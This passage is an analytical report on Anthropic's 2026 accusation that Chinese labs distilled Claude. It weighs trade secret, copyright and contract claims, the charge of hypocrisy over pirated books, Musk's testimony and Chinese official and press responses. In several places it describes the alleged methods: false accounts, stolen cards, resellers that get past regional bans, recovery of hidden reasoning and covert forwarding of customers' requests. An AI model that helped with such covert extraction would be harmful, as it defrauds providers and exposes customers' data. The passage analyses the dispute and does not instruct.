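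The most useful precedent for Anthropic is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. An appeals court held in 2020 that collecting them this way could be improper even though anyone could look up individual quotes. Anthropic could argue that 13 million exchanges through false accounts were improper for the same reason. But Compulife had a secret database, and the bot copied a large part of it. Claude's answers, by contrast, do not contain its parameters, and Variant says no court has held that answers can stand in for the secrets behind them.

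Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could get full, non-public reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both found ways to recover it. In the original campaigns, Anthropic had said only that Moonshot had tried. If Anthropic can prove the newer allegation, it has a stronger trade secret claim over the later campaigns than over the original ones.

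A lab could also say that it used Claude to check its own model, not to train it. Tishler notes that the two kinds of traffic look alike, since both involve many structured questions and saved answers. MiniMax could offer some support for this defence because it has published comparisons of its models with Claude. The defence would not excuse improper acquisition, which can break the law even if nobody trains on the material.

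### Copyright

To sue for copyright infringement, Anthropic would need to own a protected work that a lab had copied. The labs copied Claude's answers, but the US Copyright Office does not register text that a machine wrote without enough human creativity. If a human did contribute enough, the author is more likely to be Claude's user than Anthropic. The labs did not copy Claude's parameters, and Henderson and Lemley think a model's parameters are probably unprotected too, since an automated process sets them.

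A New York Times article quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* also says copyright may not apply, because distillation copies a system's behavior, not its exact text. Sokhansanj thinks patents don't help either, because distillation does not copy a patented method.

Even with a valid copyright, Anthropic would face the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without permission, particularly for a new purpose. Anthropic could cite a 2025 ruling in which a judge rejected that defence from ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. But people, not an AI, had written those summaries, and the judge limited the ruling to AI that doesn't generate text. ROSS also appealed.

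Fair use is also Anthropic's defence when copyright owners sue it. The law firm Winston & Strawn identified the same difficulty for OpenAI in *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, since OpenAI complained about DeepSeek while defending its own use of New York Times articles.

### Whether Anthropic has sued

Anthropic does not appear to have sued any of the three labs, though a private arbitration could have escaped notice. It had announced no lawsuit by the day after the accusation, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and in August Variant was still discussing one as a hypothetical. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic took its June accusation against Alibaba to US senators. A lawsuit would have been unusual, since Henderson and Lemley found in 2024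 that no model developer had yet gone to court over its terms of use.

A lawsuit would let the labs challenge Anthropic's evidence and demand details of how it detects distillation. The labs could also cite arguments Anthropic has made as a defendant. Reddit has sued Anthropic, alleging that it collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic argued that federal law displaced the contract claim because it was really a copyright claim. If Anthropic sued MiniMax for breach of contract, MiniMax could make the same argument and quote Anthropic's filings in support.

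In March 2026 a federal judge rejected Anthropic's argument for the purpose of deciding which court should hear the Reddit case, and sent the case back to state court, where Anthropic raised the argument again. Nothing formally prevents Anthropic from arguing the opposite in a case of its own, but it would have to explain why Reddit's terms are different.

### What Elon Musk and online critics wrote

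Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, responded on X on 23 February, the day of the accusation. In the post, reproduced by Finviz, he wrote, "Anthropic is guilty of stealing training data at massive scale and has had to ..." According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Vs Musk*, Musk also cited Community Notes, which X users write to add context to posts, about a $1.5 billion settlement.

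Musk got some of this wrong. There is one known settlement, for $1.5 billion. It ended a civil case, in which nobody is found guilty of a crime, and it concerned pirated books, not all of Anthropic's training data. Two months before Musk's comments, a group of writers had sued xAI, Anthropic and four other companies over the alleged use of pirated books. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported that xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

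Musk's tone later changed. By July, Anthropic was paying roughly $1.25 billion a month for computing infrastructure controlled by his company SpaceX, and he said publicly that he would not use the arrangement to "kill" Anthropic, the Miami Herald reported.

Other critics pointed to how Anthropic had trained Claude. Lichtenberg described a sceptical reaction that brought up the authors' settlement and the Reddit case. A commenter on Reddit wrote "How the turn tables", a garbled line from the television comedy *The Office*. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) illustrated its legal commentary with a joke about a cat that reports another cat for fishing from the pier they share. The Free Press Journal's *You've Stolen Data Too* also criticised Anthropic's motive, saying the company had clearly designed the announcement to build pressure over chip exports. Critics in China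 made the hypocrisy charge as well.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The settlement was in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It had also bought print books, scanned them and used the scans.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning copies that Anthropic had bought. *Artificial Intelligence Company Pays $1.5 Billion in Settlement, but Did It Really Lose?* (Yona, 2025) suggests that these rulings made the case partly a victory for Anthropic. But Alsup also held that fair use did not cover downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library, and he left the damages for a trial.

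Anthropic settled in September 2025, before that trial could take place. It agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works:

500,000 × $3,000 = $1.5 billion

US law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a jury could have awarded as much as $75 billion. A lawyer quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) thought the settlement's $3,000 per work was manageable for a company as valuable as Anthropic, though perhaps not for smaller companies.

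The critics are therefore right that Anthropic took books without permission, but the court did not hold that training on them was unlawful. Other copyright owners have since made similar accusations. When Anthropic accused the labs, music publishers had a new case pending against it, alleging that it had used file-sharing software to download pirated lyrics, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reported another suit in August.

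### The hypocrisy argument

The critics' argument can be set out in four lines:

1. Anthropic trained Claude on other people's work without their consent.
2. The three labs trained their models on Claude's answers without Anthropic's consent.
3. Like cases deserve like judgment.
4. So Anthropic can't condemn the labs while defending its own conduct.

The first premise is well supported. Buying a book doesn't mean its author agreed to AI training, and Anthropic pirated some books instead of buying them. In a 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office, quoted by Computer Weekly, Anthropic defended training on copyrighted works as "analysis (of statistical relationships between words and concepts)". A lab that trains on Claude's answers could describe its work in the same words.

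The second premise depends on Anthropic's account of the three labs. Most of the disagreement is about whether the two cases are alike enough for the third premise to apply.

The labs have the stronger case on payment. If the accounts paid for what they used, Anthropic received something for its answers, whereas it paid nothing for the pirated books until the authors sued. Anthropic has the stronger case on terms, because it explicitly forbade AI training and whoever opened the accounts agreed, while a novelist who published in 2010 had no reason to think of forbidding it. This difference does not apply to all of Claude's training data, though. Reddit says its user agreement also restricted what Anthropic could do, and that Anthropic ignored it.

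Using false accounts is a separate wrong from copying, and Anthropic's critics haven't shown that it did this to obtain books. But it did get books from sites that had no right to distribute them. Alsup ruled separately on Anthropic's training and its acquisition of the books, and the labs' case could be judged the same way. By that standard, Anthropic's training was lawful but its pirated library was not. The labs' training might also be lawful, even though their use of false accounts was not.

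That would let Anthropic object to the accounts without contradicting itself. It would have more trouble objecting to the labs learning from Claude, especially since it calls distillation legitimate when companies use it on their own models.

**Direct competition.** A model trained on Claude's programming answers can replace Claude for a customer who wants a programming assistant, whereas Claude does not replace a particular novel in the same way. Variant accepts that this difference matters in fair use cases and could let Anthropic defend its own training while objecting to distillation. But Claude can compete with some of the people whose work it learned from, such as writers of advertising copy. When the writers who sued in *Bartz* complained about competing works, Judge Alsup compared this to objecting that schools teach children to write. Two days later, another judge in the same court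 disagreed with him in a case against Meta, so this part of the law is unsettled.

Competition also isn't wrong in itself. Henderson and Lemley observe that AI companies trained on content collected from others and now use their terms of use to stop others from doing the same to them. Sokhansanj adds that the leading labs benefited from open-source software and published research. The largest companies will be harder to challenge if they may learn from everyone else while barring others from learning from them.

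**Security.** Distillation might spread hacking ability to a model with weaker safeguards, a risk that copying a novel doesn't pose. This reply doesn't depend on who owns Claude's answers. If the danger is real, a government could reasonably act on it even if Anthropic had pirated every book it used. But the same concern would apply to a lab that developed equally dangerous abilities without Claude, so it supports limits on risky models more than a complaint about theft. The strength of the concern also depends on how much ability the labs gained, which nobody has measured.

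The replies about terms of service and false accounts show that Anthropic can object to how the labs gained access to Claude without contradicting itself. But those replies don't justify calling all learning from Claude theft while defending learning from books as analysis.

### Inconsistent or false

The charge of hypocrisy does not show that the accusation is false. *Bartz* contains no evidence about who sent prompts to Claude in the winter of 2025–26, and whether Anthropic licensed the books it used does not affect the answer.

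The argument works only if the accusation is largely true. If the labs did not train on Claude's answers, they did not do to Anthropic what it had done to authors, and the second premise is false. A critic can't consistently say of the same conduct both that Anthropic invented it and that the labs merely did what Anthropic does.

Anthropic's record could still affect how far people trust its judgement of what counts as illicit. The company has a commercial reason to define the word to cover its competitors' methods and not its own. That is a reason to examine its definition and ask for its evidence, but it isn't evidence against the claim about the 24,000 accounts.

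### Musk's testimony about xAI

Musk's own position became harder to defend that spring, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt asked if that meant yes, Musk said, "Partly." *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* reports the same answer. Tishler adds that Musk called it standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI", and that reporters heard gasps in the courtroom.

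Musk said "partly" but did not say how many answers xAI had collected or which versions of Grok were trained on them. Checking a model against a rival is also different from training on the rival's answers. He was speaking about OpenAI's models, not Claude. The reported testimony includes nothing about false accounts or proxy services, so it doesn't show that xAI did everything Anthropic accuses the three labs of doing.

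It does support the critics' claim that American companies distil each other's models. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have been closer to this ordinary practice than to the much larger campaigns attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax. The comparison applies only to the amount of distillation, because DeepSeek allegedly used fraudulent accounts too.

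## The response in China

In February 2026, the Chinese government said almost nothing about Anthropic's accusation. By September, after the US government had taken up the accusation, China's Commerce Ministry was rejecting it at length and threatening countermeasures. Commentators and the business press reacted sooner. Most attacked Anthropic, though some later criticised the Chinese labs as well.

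### Officials and the accused companies in February

Anthropic published its accusation at 2 a.m. Beijing time on 24 February. At the Foreign Ministry's briefing later that day, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked spokesperson Mao Ning to comment. She replied, "I'm not familiar with that," according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*.

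Spokespeople often use this phrase to avoid a question, so it doesn't show that the ministry was unaware of the accusation. Mao also told Reuters that she wasn't familiar with the claim that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips, but added that China had repeatedly stated its position on American chip exports. She mentioned no position on distillation. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript for 25 February contains no question about Anthropic.

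The Chinese embassy in Washington doesn't appear to have commented on the February accusation either. Its remarks to Reuters that week were about chips.

Moonshot and MiniMax gave no formal response, according to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, a translated article from the Chinese business press. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have answered publicly. Silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a lawyer might advise even an innocent company not to discuss a foreign rival's allegations. But the public lacks the labs' explanation of who opened the accounts and why.

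Moonshot did tell reporters about its business, saying that it was about to complete a funding round of more than $700 million and that its Kimi K2.5 model had earned more in 20 days than the company had in all of 2025. Deep News presented such results as an answer to Anthropic. The results show that customers liked the models, but a model that had learned from Claude could be just as popular.

### MiniMax's share price

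MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong on 9 January. Its shares fell more than 13% on Monday 23 February, but trading ended hours before Anthropic published its accusation. On the first morning after the post, the shares were up 5.5% by 11:05 a.m., Lv and Zhang reported for the financial news service Yicai in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*.

The accusation could still have held the price back. Zhipu, which Anthropic had not yet accused, also fell on Monday and also recovered on Tuesday. The prices that Lv and Zhang reported allow a rough comparison:

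| Company | Peak on 20 February | Close on 23 February (calculated) | Morning of 24 February | Share of the fall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | HK$970 | about HK$840 | HK$886.50 | about 36% |
| Zhipu | HK$725 | about HK$560 | HK$649 | about 54% |

MiniMax recovered less of its loss than Zhipu did, but Zhipu is a poor benchmark because it had just appealed for help with a shortage of computing power and admitted handling a product launch badly, so its shares were moving for reasons unrelated to the accusation. One morning's prices are also weak evidence of the effect over the following months.

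### The press, commentators and programmers

Some Chinese reports were neutral. Solidot's *Anthropic 指控三家中国 AI 公司蒸馏数据训练模型*, a short item on a technology news site, repeated Anthropic's figures and called distillation 较为常见 ("fairly common") in AI. It also said Anthropic's terms forbid secretly collecting data for distillation.

Much of the commentary was hostile to Anthropic. According to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a survey by the English-language newsletter ChinaTalk, writers often used the phrase 贼喊捉贼, "a thief crying 'stop thief'", accusing Anthropic of training Claude on other people's work without permission. Many were already angry about Anthropic's September 2025 rule against Chinese-owned customers.

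The business site 36Kr called Anthropic's post a lobbying document, timed to help the company in its dispute with the Pentagon. The timing is only weak evidence for that theory, since several other events could explain the date.

Two columns on the news site Guancha reached different conclusions. One, Guanxin, argued that Anthropic had accidentally advertised open-source AI by revealing that it could trace requests to individual researchers. ChinaTalk found this argument a little presumptuous, because companies that sell access to open models can also see their customers' requests. Customers can avoid this only by running the model on their own computers.

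Guanxin's worry about surveillance looked more reasonable a few months later. In July the newsletter ChinAI summarised a Chinese report that Anthropic had hidden code in its programming tool, Claude Code, to identify Chinese users. After people discovered the code, Anthropic described it as protection against distillation and said it would remove the code. Alibaba then issued an internal order to remove Claude.

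The other Guancha column, Xinzhi Observatory, was more sympathetic. It said that Amodei feared powerful AI in anyone's hands, which would explain why Anthropic had resisted both Chinese distillation and the Pentagon's demands. But it also said that Anthropic had, in effect, joined America's technological rivalry with China.

When the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic at the end of that week, many Chinese social media users enjoyed the irony, because the company had campaigned for restrictions on Chinese firms and now faced a label these users associated with Huawei. The Paper, a state-affiliated news outlet, treated the blacklisting mainly as a conflict between Silicon Valley and Washington.

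Programmers in China seem to judge Claude Code separately from Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that people in China sometimes call Claude 反华AI ("anti-China AI"), yet programmers there are fans of Claude Code. They presumably reach it through resellers or other indirect routes, as the labs allegedly did.

### How the official position hardened

China's diplomats became more direct in April, after the White House made the accusation in a memo on distillation. The Chinese embassy said it opposed "the baseless allegations" and that China took intellectual property seriously, according to *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*.

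The next response came after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5. On 23 July the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed politicising technology and trade, and that doing so would only disrupt AI development worldwide. The newspaper Beijing Youth Daily published his full reply, which does not address whether Moonshot had used Claude.

Four days later, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called American threats of sanctions "AI hegemonism". It argued that Chinese and American models had come out very close together, and that some Chinese models were already ahead in certain abilities. It also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

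The argument from release dates is somewhat persuasive against the charge about Fable 5, which came out only weeks before Kimi K3. It is much less persuasive against the February accusation, because a lab could have spent months collecting answers from older Claude models.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in their advisory. The next day Mao Ning, who had said in February that she was "not familiar" with the subject, told reporters that China's AI came from technological self-reliance and open cooperation. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the Foreign Ministry had not addressed any of the allegations against particular companies.

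The Commerce Ministry issued its own statement the same day, calling the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation 于事无凭，于法无据 (without basis in fact or law). It said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to the translation in the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry also offered to discuss the subject in the AI talks that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

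The ministry rejected the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation but did not say that Chinese labs had never trained on American models' answers. It also complained of American threats over 中国企业蒸馏行为 ("Chinese companies' distillation activities"). That phrase may be shorthand for what Washington alleges, but it could also imply that some distillation took place. The statement did not mention fraudulent accounts.

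The ministry did, however, attack the rules that those accounts allegedly got around. It accused some American AI companies of abusing their market position by imposing 霸王条款 (roughly "bullying terms"), such as broad geographical restrictions. This was one of the few points at which the ministry came close to the dispute over access. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, left the complaint out. Even if Anthropic's regional ban is unfair, that wouldn't excuse using a stolen credit card to get past it.

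All of this came a day before Anthropic's September report, so the ministry was not answering the new claims about customers' data. The Foreign Ministry responded to that report by opposing what it called distortion of the facts and smears against China, as Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈* reported on 11 September. But China's internet regulator was soon investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the alleged leak of user data.

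### How well the counter-arguments hold up

The Commerce Ministry's main defence is that distillation is a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and widespread, so this defence does not contradict its accusation of covert access through false accounts. The defence is a better objection to the word "attack". Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation is "often blurry", TechInformed reported.

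The ministry's claim that US companies distilled Chinese models is hard to check because it named no companies. Even if the claim is right, the two cases differ on permission. The ministry itself says Chinese open-source models are available to companies worldwide, including American ones, while Anthropic had refused the three labs any access.

The argument that the exchanges were too few to matter comes mostly from outside China. Lambert applied it only to DeepSeek. Even if the exchanges had a negligible effect, that wouldn't make the accounts genuine.

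An Bo, another professor at Nanyang, made a broader version of the argument in September. In *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*, an article in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, Feng, Chen and Jing (2026) quoted him as rejecting the US agencies' claim that distillation was the "core" of the Chinese labs' work. He said the public evidence showed that the labs had found ways to train with fewer chips, lower numerical precision and better model designs, whether or not they had used American models' outputs. This is a fair reply to the agencies' claim, but it leaves open whether the labs also distilled Claude.

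Critics have a stronger case when they complain about evidence. Deep News called Anthropic's claims unsubstantiated, and outsiders still can't check the account records or the metadata. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) made the same complaint about the September advisory. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers also made it about the White House's charge in July.

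But the labs have records too. Stan noted that the US agencies had made unusually specific claims, which the companies could have rebutted one by one. MiniMax, for example, could say whether its staff had used Claude through resellers, and for what.

Deep News also reported an argument that Anthropic's methods of tracing the labs have no legal standing, because distillation resembles lawful reverse engineering. This confuses whether distillation is legal with whether Anthropic can identify who did it. Metadata might show who sent the requests even if a court would allow what they did with the answers.

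Many Chinese critics say Anthropic's real aim is to hold back Chinese competitors. In June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian also accused Anthropic of using litigation to build barriers, although it doesn't appear to have sued any of the labs.

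The charge about motive is partly true, since Anthropic's February post openly argued for keeping chip controls. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic might have gone public to build a case against Chinese firms. But a company can want restrictions on its rivals and still be right about what they did. A reader replying to Lambert said that Anthropic's ban on training competing models applies to everyone, so American academics and start-ups have reason to worry about it too.

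Chinese writers are also right that Anthropic took books without permission, but that has no bearing on who opened the accounts.

### Chinese criticism of the labs

On 12 September the business site Huxiu republished a long essay titled *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢*, or "The founders of China's large-model companies are politically foolish". The writer, who uses the name 野生编辑部 ("Wild Editorial Desk"), calls Anthropic a hypocrite and says readers may believe or doubt its allegations, but also treats the labs' conduct as a serious mistake.

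It begins by separating three practices that Anthropic had grouped under the term "distillation attack". Training a competing model on Claude's answers is closest to breach of contract. Opening accounts with false identities and stolen cards is fraud. Secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude deceives those customers and sends their data abroad, and need not involve distillation. The writer thinks Anthropic combined the three to get Congress to outlaw training on another model's outputs.

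This criticism fits the September report better than the February post, which covered only the first two charges. Separating the charges is still useful because each needs its own evidence. The Commerce Ministry had answered little of the accusation, since "everyone distils" responds only to the first charge. The writer still admired the ministry's tactics, commenting 不跟你争事实，跟你争定义 ("It doesn't argue with you about facts, it argues about definitions").

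In June TMTPost's *急眼的Anthropic炒作蒸馏，背后是叙事权之战* ("A rattled Anthropic hypes distillation") had also described the dispute as a contest over definitions and legitimacy.

According to the Huxiu essay, founders expected Anthropic, at worst, to ban their accounts or sue them. They did not foresee that an American company could take a contract dispute to Congress and turn it into a national security issue, where an allegation can scare off investors even if no one proves it in court. The writer also blames investors, whose funds last only a few years and who judged the labs by benchmark scores. Compliance staff had little influence in such companies.

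The essay also describes an engineering failure. The people who built the systems for collecting Claude's reasoning considered whether the accounts would work and whether Anthropic would ban them, but not what their own customers might be typing, so they failed to filter out confidential files before sending requests abroad. This explanation assumes that Anthropic's account of the forwarded requests is broadly correct, but the writer offers no independent evidence for it.

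ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the essay's example of better judgement. Anthropic did not accuse it in February or September. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told its AI researchers on 6 August that the company would not rely on distillation even if it fell behind for a while. The writer attributes this decision to ByteDance's long fight with the US government over TikTok, which taught it how Washington treats Chinese companies that hold sensitive data. Liang Rubo, another ByteDance executive, denied that outside pressure was the reason and said the company wanted its researchers to build strong technical foundations.

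The writer wants the other labs to keep distillation as a way of catching up, but with prepared questions, personal information stripped out and real customers' data kept completely separate. These steps would protect the customers, though a lab that distilled Claude this way would still be breaking Anthropic's terms.

Liu Dian, a Fudan University researcher quoted in the essay, said Chinese companies should do more than look for other ways to reach foreign models. He said they should also improve their own computing and training, and take intellectual property, terms of service and data rules more seriously, so that foreign rivals have less to use against them.
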